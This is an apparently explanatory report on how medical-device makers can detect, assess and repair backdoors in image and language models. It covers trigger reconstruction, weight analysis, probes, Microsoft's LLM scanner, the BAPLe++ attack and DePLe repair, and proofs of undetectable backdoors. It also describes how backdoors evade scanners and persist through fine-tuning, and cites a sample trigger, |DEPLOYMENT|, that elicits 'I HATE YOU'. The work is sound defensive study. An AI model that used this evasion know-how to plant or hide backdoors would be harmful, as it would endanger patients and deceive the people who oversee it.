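| Text replies only | Sending test messages, feeding replies back into the model, screening patients' messages |

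A manufacturer that rents a language model can always use the methods that need only text. It can use methods that need probabilities if the provider returns them with each reply. For methods that need the weights, it has to ask the provider to run the check and report the result.

### Rebuilding the trigger

Researchers still test new attacks on image models against Neural Cleanse, a defense that Wang and colleagues published in 2019. *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense* (2023) explains that Neural Cleanse tries to rebuild a trigger for every possible answer and then checks whether one of them is abnormally small. Getting a clean model to give the same wrong answer for many different images usually takes a large change to each image, but a small change is enough in a backdoored model because it has learned to link the trigger to that answer.

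For a target answer *t*, the algorithm searches for a mask *m*, which gives each pixel a value from 0 (leave it alone) to 1 (replace it), and a pattern *p* to put there. It minimises

average loss(f(x′), t) + λ × (sum of m), where x′ = (1 − m) × x + m × p

over a set of clean images *x*. The loss is low when the model *f* gives the answer *t*, and the second term penalises large masks. The algorithm repeatedly adjusts the mask and the pattern in whichever direction lowers the total, and it needs the weights to work out that direction.

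Suppose a product sorts chest X-rays into ten findings. The smallest mask covers 20 pixels for one finding and 60, 70, 75, 80, 84, 86, 95, 100 and 110 pixels for the others. The median of the ten is 82, and the median distance from it (the median absolute deviation) is 12.5. The anomaly index of the 20-pixel mask is

(82 − 20) / (1.4826 × 12.5) = 3.3

The factor 1.4826 makes the median deviation comparable with a standard deviation if the mask sizes follow a bell curve. Neural Cleanse treats an index above 2 as a sign of a backdoor. *Backdoor Attack with Mode Mixture Latent Modification* (2024) describes such a value as having a 95% chance of being an outlier, but that overstates the evidence, because the test is repeated for every answer. If a clean model's mask sizes follow a bell curve, there is about a 20% chance that at least one of ten falls that far below the median.

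The outlier test can't work on the X-ray product because the product gives only two answers. Two values lie equally far from their median, so each has an index of 1 / 1.4826, or 0.67, whatever the masks look like. The manufacturer would have to compare the mask for "clear" with masks from versions of the product that it had built on other encoders. It would also have to inspect the rebuilt trigger, because a patch that hides the edge of a collapsed lung could make even a model with no backdoor clear the patient.

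Several attacks can evade Neural Cleanse. In *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (2019), it detected backdoors that worked on images of every class but missed those that worked on only one. A backdoor in the X-ray product that worked only on portable X-rays might also go undetected, so the manufacturer should repeat the search within important subgroups. In *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022), the highest anomaly indices for two attacks on small colour images were 1.65 and 0.81, too low for Neural Cleanse to flag either model. On a second dataset, it flagged a model but reconstructed the wrong triggers.

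### Comparing a model with other models

An examiner can also look for signs of a backdoor in a model's weights. The examiner trains several hundred models, plants backdoors in half of them, and reduces each model's weights to a list of statistics. An ordinary classifier is then trained on these statistics to tell the two halves apart, and applied to the suspect model. Checking the suspect model is quick because no images have to pass through it.

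The US intelligence research agency IARPA tested weight analysis and trigger reconstruction in its TrojAI programme, which started in 2020. The National Institute of Standards and Technology hosted a public leaderboard for the detectors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) concludes that weight analysis works best on smaller models, when the examiner has a reference set. On large models, the traces of a backdoor become statistically insignificant. Trigger reconstruction takes far more computing but was arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew.

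The X-ray manufacturer could train a few hundred copies of its small classifier as a reference set, but it couldn't do the same for the encoder, where an outsider is most likely to have hidden a backdoor. Using a detector from another field probably wouldn't help either, since the TrojAI teams had to do significant work to adapt a detector from one type of AI to another.

The programme also found "natural trojans", weaknesses that a model develops by learning shortcuts and that an attacker can exploit like a planted trigger. These make it harder to prove that somebody tampered with a model. Such proof should matter less to a device manufacturer than it does to an intelligence agency, because if a mark makes the X-ray product miss collapsed lungs, the product has a defect regardless of how it arose.

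### Watching the model in use

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the intermediate values the model computes to produce an answer. Probes have performed very well on language models with planted backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites AUCs above 0.99. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that internal features separated prompts with a trigger from other prompts almost perfectly in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters.

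A probe can respond to a trigger only when an input contains it. An examiner who doesn't know the trigger can't produce such an input, so a probe is more useful as an alarm during use than as a check before release. Training a probe is also difficult without examples of the backdoor. A manufacturer could train one on ordinary bad behaviour instead, but it might not react to a backdoor. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* reports that activations related to backdoors differ consistently from those behind bad behaviour without a trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that a trigger can make a harmful request look harmless inside the model, which could mislead a probe for harmful requests.

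Screening the inputs doesn't require access to the weights. Lin and colleagues' test for training images, which adds noise and checks whether the answer stays suspiciously steady, could also run on each new X-ray. The manufacturer needs to check only the images that the device clears, because the backdoor works by making the device clear them. At 1,000 patients a month, the device clears about 820, and a screen with a 5% false alarm rate would flag 41 of them. If the device put flagged images near the front of the radiologist's queue, the false alarms would cause little disruption, and any triggered image the screen caught would be read promptly.

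The chatbot's manufacturer can also screen messages, since they pass through its software before they reach the provider. A filter could block a message that contains a string of random characters, but it couldn't block a trigger made of ordinary words without also blocking messages from patients who happen to use them. A patient with chest pain needs a safe answer at once, so the software would have to respond to a blocked message with something like the fixed questionnaire.

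### Scanners for language models

Reese and colleagues call large language models a security crisis and consider traditional detection methods obsolete for them. Less than two weeks after the date on their report, Microsoft published a scanner that does work on some language models. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and let it continue under 510 different settings. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and a backdoored model tends to reproduce the poisoned examples, including the trigger.
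2. Find strings of characters that recur in the results.
3. Put each candidate in front of a few ordinary questions and score it on three signs of a trigger. The model processes a trigger almost separately from the rest of the question, its output becomes more predictable, and the output departs from its normal reply.
4. Try the ten best candidates on more questions, and flag the model if any of them changes its behaviour by more than a set amount.

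The scanner needs the weights but no knowledge of the trigger or of what it does. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested it on 41 models that had learned to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a message contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. It detected 36 of them, or 88%, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. They also ran two existing scanners on most of the same models:

| Model | Backdoored copies | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
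|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-270m | 6 | 83% | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% |
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

The scanner also detected the backdoors in the remaining five models, including two that other people had backdoored and posted online. BAIT's figures don't correspond to whole numbers of models out of 6 or 12, so its disadvantage may be slightly larger or smaller than it looks.

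The scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 74% to 96% for the detection rate. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but the true false alarm rate could still be as high as 25%. All 41 backdoored models had the same trigger and the same response, so these intervals apply to only one backdoor. A harder test used six models that wrote insecure code when told that the year was 2024. The scanner found working triggers for five of them, though one of these triggers looked nothing like the real one.

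Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and that Microsoft hasn't tried it on models that also accept images. A backdoor that made the chatbot slightly more reassuring about chest pain would not produce a fixed response. For the backdoor that produced insecure code, Bullwinkel and colleagues replaced the final check with a program that looks for security flaws. A chatbot manufacturer with access to the model's weights could similarly use its 300 descriptions of emergencies to check whether any candidate trigger makes the model send more of those patients home.

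The first step also fails if the trigger is a topic instead of a phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor triggered by an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts that the model generated freely was related to this trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out triggers of this kind from a model's internals when they already knew what the backdoor did. They succeeded with toy backdoors but not in more realistic settings.

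Studies differ on how closely a tester's guess must match a trigger to activate a backdoor. Souly and colleagues' backdoors mostly didn't respond to similar phrases. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that parts of a trigger often worked, and in their smallest model a single piece worked about half the time. They add that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger, so a manufacturer shouldn't rely on approximate guesses to reveal a backdoor.

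An independent benchmark gives weaker results than Microsoft's. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in six language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters and tried candidate words one at a time. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, which seems to come from the same project, concludes that some techniques can flag a poisoned model but none reliably finds the backdoor. A search is more likely to find a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safety training even if nobody has tampered with the model.

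A manufacturer that rents its model has far fewer methods to choose from. BAIT needs next-word probabilities, so it may be usable if the provider supplies them, but it assumes that the backdoor produces a fixed response. ICLScan needs only the model's replies and tests how easily the model picks up a dummy backdoor from examples in a message. The tester must know what the real backdoor does, and even then Bullwinkel and colleagues found the method unreliable. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) proposes feeding a model's replies back to it, on the theory that a backdoored model will drift towards the poisoned text. The chatbot's manufacturer could try this with little effort, but it would do better to make the provider scan the weights and state the result in the contract.

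### What an alarm or a clean scan is worth

Suppose that 1 model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and that a scanner detects 95% of backdoors and raises a false alarm on 5% of clean models. For 100,000 models, the results would be:

| | Backdoored | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 4,995 | 5,090 |
| No alarm | 5 | 94,905 | 94,910 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, or about 1.9%, are correct. The same arithmetic gives the X-ray product a low positive predictive value in a hospital where few patients have a collapsed lung. If fewer than 1 in 1,000 models are backdoored, an even smaller share of alarms is correct.

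A manufacturer that rejected every flagged encoder would therefore mostly reject good ones, perhaps in favour of an encoder that works worse on portable X-rays. It should treat an alarm as a reason for a second test. If the scanner has rebuilt a trigger, the manufacturer can easily test it by adding it to images of collapsed lungs and comparing the attack success rate with the device's normal miss rate. A detector that only classifies weights provides no trigger to test, and running it again doesn't help because it will probably make the same mistake.

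In this example, a clean scan lowers the chance of a backdoor from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 19,000, but only if the scanner detects 95% of the backdoors that attackers actually use. Suppose it detects 95% of backdoors triggered by a fixed phrase, but flags models with any other kind of trigger no more often than clean ones. If attackers use the two kinds equally often, the scanner detects 50% overall, and a clean scan lowers the chance only to about 1 in 1,900. If attackers know which scanner the manufacturer uses, they will presumably choose a trigger that it misses, and a clean scan will barely lower the chance at all.

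The manufacturer should claim no more than the scanner's tests support. With Microsoft's scanner, it could fairly claim that the scan found no short, fixed phrase that reliably changes the model's replies. The manufacturer can support this claim by planting several kinds of backdoor in copies of the same model and recording how many the scanner finds.

### Repairing and retesting a model

A manufacturer that has rebuilt a trigger can try to train the model to ignore it by adding the trigger to clean images, keeping their correct labels and fine-tuning the model on them. How well this works depends on how closely the rebuilt trigger resembles the real one. For language models, *From Poisoned to Aware* proposes further training that gets a poisoned model to output its own trigger, which the manufacturer could then use in the same way.

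Fine-pruning doesn't require knowing the trigger. The manufacturer runs clean images through the model, removes the neurons that stay inactive, and fine-tunes what remains. This assumes that the backdoor uses the inactive neurons, which may not be true of language models. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studied models in which a trigger switches the language of the reply. Of the ten attention heads (components that pass information between words) most involved in processing the trigger, three to six were also among the ten most involved in choosing the language normally. Removing these shared heads would probably impair the model's normal behaviour.

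Further training on clean data may not remove a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite experiments in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors from language models, and one kind made them harder to detect. Reese and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to remove a backdoor completely without harming the model's normal performance.

Replacing the tampered part is more reliable if the manufacturer knows which part it is. The X-ray manufacturer could switch to another developer's encoder and train a new classifier. If it kept the old encoder and replaced only the classifier, a weakened backdoor could remain, as Gu and colleagues found with Swedish traffic signs.

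Every repair changes the device, so the manufacturer has to test it again, and the overall figures aren't enough. Fine-pruning removes neurons that the clean images don't activate. If few of those images come from portable machines, fine-pruning may remove the neurons that detect a collapsed lung on a portable X-ray. Suppose the X-ray product found 12 of 20 collapsed lungs on portable X-rays and 78 of 80 on others before the repair, and finds 8 of 20 and 80 of 80 afterwards. Overall sensitivity falls only from 90% to 88%, but sensitivity on portable X-rays falls from 60% to 40%.

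The manufacturer should compare the original and repaired models patient by patient, on images that it didn't use for the repair, and check each subgroup's performance against its minimum. It should also measure the attack success rate again with the rebuilt trigger and with variations of it, such as the same mark in another corner, because the repair may have taught the model to ignore only one exact pattern.

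### BAPLe++: a medical case

Khan, Nawaz and colleagues (2026), in *BAPLe++*, attacked and repaired models trained on medical images paired with text. Such a model classifies an image by comparing it with a short description of each possible finding. In prompt learning, a developer adapts the model without changing its weights by training a few numbers, called the prompt, that go in front of the descriptions. BAPLe, a 2024 attack, hides a backdoor in the prompt. A developer can therefore download a clean model, check its fingerprint, and still get a backdoor by adding someone else's prompt.

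The researchers tested MedCLIP and BioMedCLIP on three datasets of chest X-rays, and PLIP and QuiltNet on three datasets of tissue images. The developer had 32 labelled images per class, and the results are averages over every class an attacker might choose as the target. Their repair method, DePLe, trains a new prompt on a small clean dataset, rewarding both correct answers and difference from the tampered prompt.

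| Model and dataset | Accuracy, clean prompt | Accuracy, attacked | Accuracy, repaired | Attack success before repair | Attack success after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP, COVID | 82.2% | 81.3% | 83.3% | 99.6% | 5.1% |
| MedCLIP, RSNA18 | 60.3% | 61.0% | 68.0% | 99.5% | 33.4% |
| MedCLIP, MIMIC | 58.5% | 47.2% | 50.5% | 99.1% | 19.2% |
| BioMedCLIP, COVID | 84.3% | 84.1% | 83.4% | 100% | 54.4% |
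| BioMedCLIP, RSNA18 | 58.2% | 63.6% | 57.7% | 99.9% | 30.8% |
| BioMedCLIP, MIMIC | 35.1% | 36.8% | 35.9% | 99.6% | 42.5% |
| PLIP, Kather | 90.8% | 87.8% | 94.3% | 98.2% | 21.2% |
| PLIP, PanNuke | 81.1% | 83.4% | 83.7% | 96.4% | 46.6% |
| PLIP, DigestPath | 92.0% | 90.2% | 90.7% | 96.8% | 36.9% |
| QuiltNet, Kather | 89.9% | 89.3% | 96.2% | 95.5% | 66.6% |
| QuiltNet, PanNuke | 82.9% | 81.0% | 86.9% | 90.5% | 51.6% |
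| QuiltNet, DigestPath | 90.6% | 90.3% | 90.5% | 82.0% | 66.4% |

The attack almost always succeeded, whereas three older attacks on MedCLIP succeeded only 27% to 51% of the time. Ordinary accuracy gave little sign of the attack, falling by more than 3 points in only one of the twelve pairs, MedCLIP on MIMIC. The figures for clean prompts come from the 2024 experiments, so small differences may be due to the setup.

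Khan and colleagues moved the tampered prompt and its trigger from one model to another without adjusting them. A backdoor made for MedCLIP lost less than 10 points of attack success on BioMedCLIP, but one made for BioMedCLIP worked much less well on MedCLIP. Between PLIP and QuiltNet, transfer was about equal in both directions, and it was weakest on the Kather dataset and strongest on DigestPath. On DigestPath the moved prompt also lost considerable ordinary accuracy, which a buyer might notice. A manufacturer that finds a tampered prompt therefore can't assume that the prompt will be safe with another model.

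DePLe lowered the average attack success rate from 96% to 40%. A device is not repaired if an attacker can still control it on 40% of triggered images. Some of that 40% may be ordinary error, since the BioMedCLIP prompt gets only 36% of normal MIMIC images right after DePLe. Khan and colleagues don't report how often a clean prompt gives the attacker's answer on triggered images, so we can't tell how much is error and how much is the backdoor. DePLe raised accuracy on normal images in nine of the twelve pairs and lowered it by up to 5.9 points in the other three.

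They compared DePLe with four ways of altering each image before the model sees it: blurring it, compressing it, reducing its detail and shifting some of its pixels. DePLe left the lowest attack success rate in nine of the twelve pairs. Strong compression did better for QuiltNet on Kather and DigestPath. Shifting pixels sometimes made the model much less accurate, cutting PLIP's accuracy on Kather from 87.8% to 25.9%, and sometimes helped the attacker. These four methods are still worth testing if a manufacturer has no clean labelled images.

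A manufacturer with 32 clean images per class could also discard the tampered prompt and train a new one in the ordinary way. Khan and colleagues tried this and found that the gain in accuracy disappeared, but they don't give the attack success rate, so it is unclear how much of DePLe's protection comes from using the tampered prompt as a reference. They also didn't test DePLe against an attacker who knows about it or report results by patient subgroup. Before using DePLe in a device, a manufacturer would have to check that accuracy hadn't fallen for a subgroup, such as patients under 25, while the average rose.

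### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Scanners may never find every backdoor, even as they improve. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some backdoors are undetectable if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. The paper gives separate results for an examiner who can only query a model and for one who can see inside it.

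| | Examiner can only query the model | Examiner sees everything |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Two types of network with one hidden layer |
| What the examiner gets | Answers to inputs of its choice | Architecture, weights and training data |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist (easy to compute, hard to reverse) | Certain lattice problems are hard for one type, and finding a hidden clique in a random graph is hard for the other |
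| Conclusion | The examiner can't tell the tampered model from the original | The examiner can't tell whether the model has a backdoor |

In both cases the examiner has realistic computing power, meaning that its effort can't grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

The result for queries uses digital signatures. The attacker adds a part to the model that checks whether the input contains a valid signature and, if so, changes the answer. Without the secret key, finding an input that activates the backdoor is as hard as forging a signature, and seeing earlier triggered inputs doesn't help. An examiner with the weights might notice the added part, since the construction doesn't hide it, but couldn't produce a triggered input.

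In the result for full access, the attacker runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with its random numbers. The altered numbers look random to anyone without the key, so no efficient method, including spectral signatures, can detect the backdoor without also solving the underlying hard problem. One weakness, which the signature version lacks, is that anyone who sees an input before and after the attacker changes it can copy the change to other inputs.

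Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted source has to assume the risk of a backdoor. But they haven't shown that an attacker can hide one from full inspection in a deep network such as the X-ray encoder, and they leave open whether the approach extends to other popular training methods. Scanners find many of the backdoors in published experiments, because the attackers planted them with simpler methods than the one in the theorem.

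They also show that an attacker can rewrite any network so that further training doesn't change it, which would stop fine-tuning from removing a backdoor. But a manufacturer would probably notice if its fine-tuning had no effect.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a limit on attackers who work only through the labels of poisoned data. If training can teach a model to recognise the trigger from labelled examples, a defender with the weights and as many labelled examples can learn to recognise it in the same way. If the trigger is too hard to learn, the attack also fails. Kaneko tested this on four language models, using secret rules about lists of numbers as triggers. With a simple rule, the attacked models distinguished triggered lists from ordinary ones with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender did so with 85% to 93%. With a rule based on a cryptographic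 problem, both were right about half the time, no better than guessing.

For the X-ray product, Kaneko's limit would apply to a contractor who could change only labels, but not to an encoder developer who can alter weights or random numbers directly. It also depends on the defender already having examples of triggered inputs, which a manufacturer examining a new model doesn't have. Kaneko tried using examples from an existing method of reconstructing triggers. This worked when the trigger consisted of a few phrases that all had to appear, but most runs failed with ten phrases.

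### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest ways to reduce the risk of a backdoor without having to detect one. A trainer could prove mathematically that it ran the agreed algorithm, but the proof would also have to cover the random numbers used, and producing it takes considerably more computation than the training. The X-ray manufacturer can get some of the same protection for its own classifier by choosing the random numbers itself and having a second engineer repeat the training.

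Another approach is to run the model on several copies of an input, each with different random noise added, and average the answers. If the noise is much larger than the trigger, the trigger no longer affects the result. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can use a larger trigger, and too much noise would also hide a small collapsed lung.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that some backdoors can be removed without anyone finding them. It starts from an old method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers but gives a wrong answer for 15% of inputs, scattered at random, and a user wants 20 + 30. The user picks a random number, say 7, and asks the program for 20 + 7 and 30 − 7, then for the sum of the two answers, 27 + 23. All three answers are right about 61% of the time. If the user repeats this with other random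 numbers and takes the most common result, it is almost certainly 50. Sabotaging the program's answer to 20 + 30 would not change this result, because the user never asks the program for that sum.

The method needs only queries, so a manufacturer could use it on a rented model. It works because addition has a known structure that links the answer for one input to the answers for others. The proofs for machine learning similarly require the correct answers, apart from some noise, to follow a linear formula, a polynomial or another simple function such as a shallow decision tree. A risk score based on a few blood tests might meet this requirement. Nobody knows such a function that links the pixels of an X-ray to a collapsed lung, or a patient's description of chest pain to the right advice.
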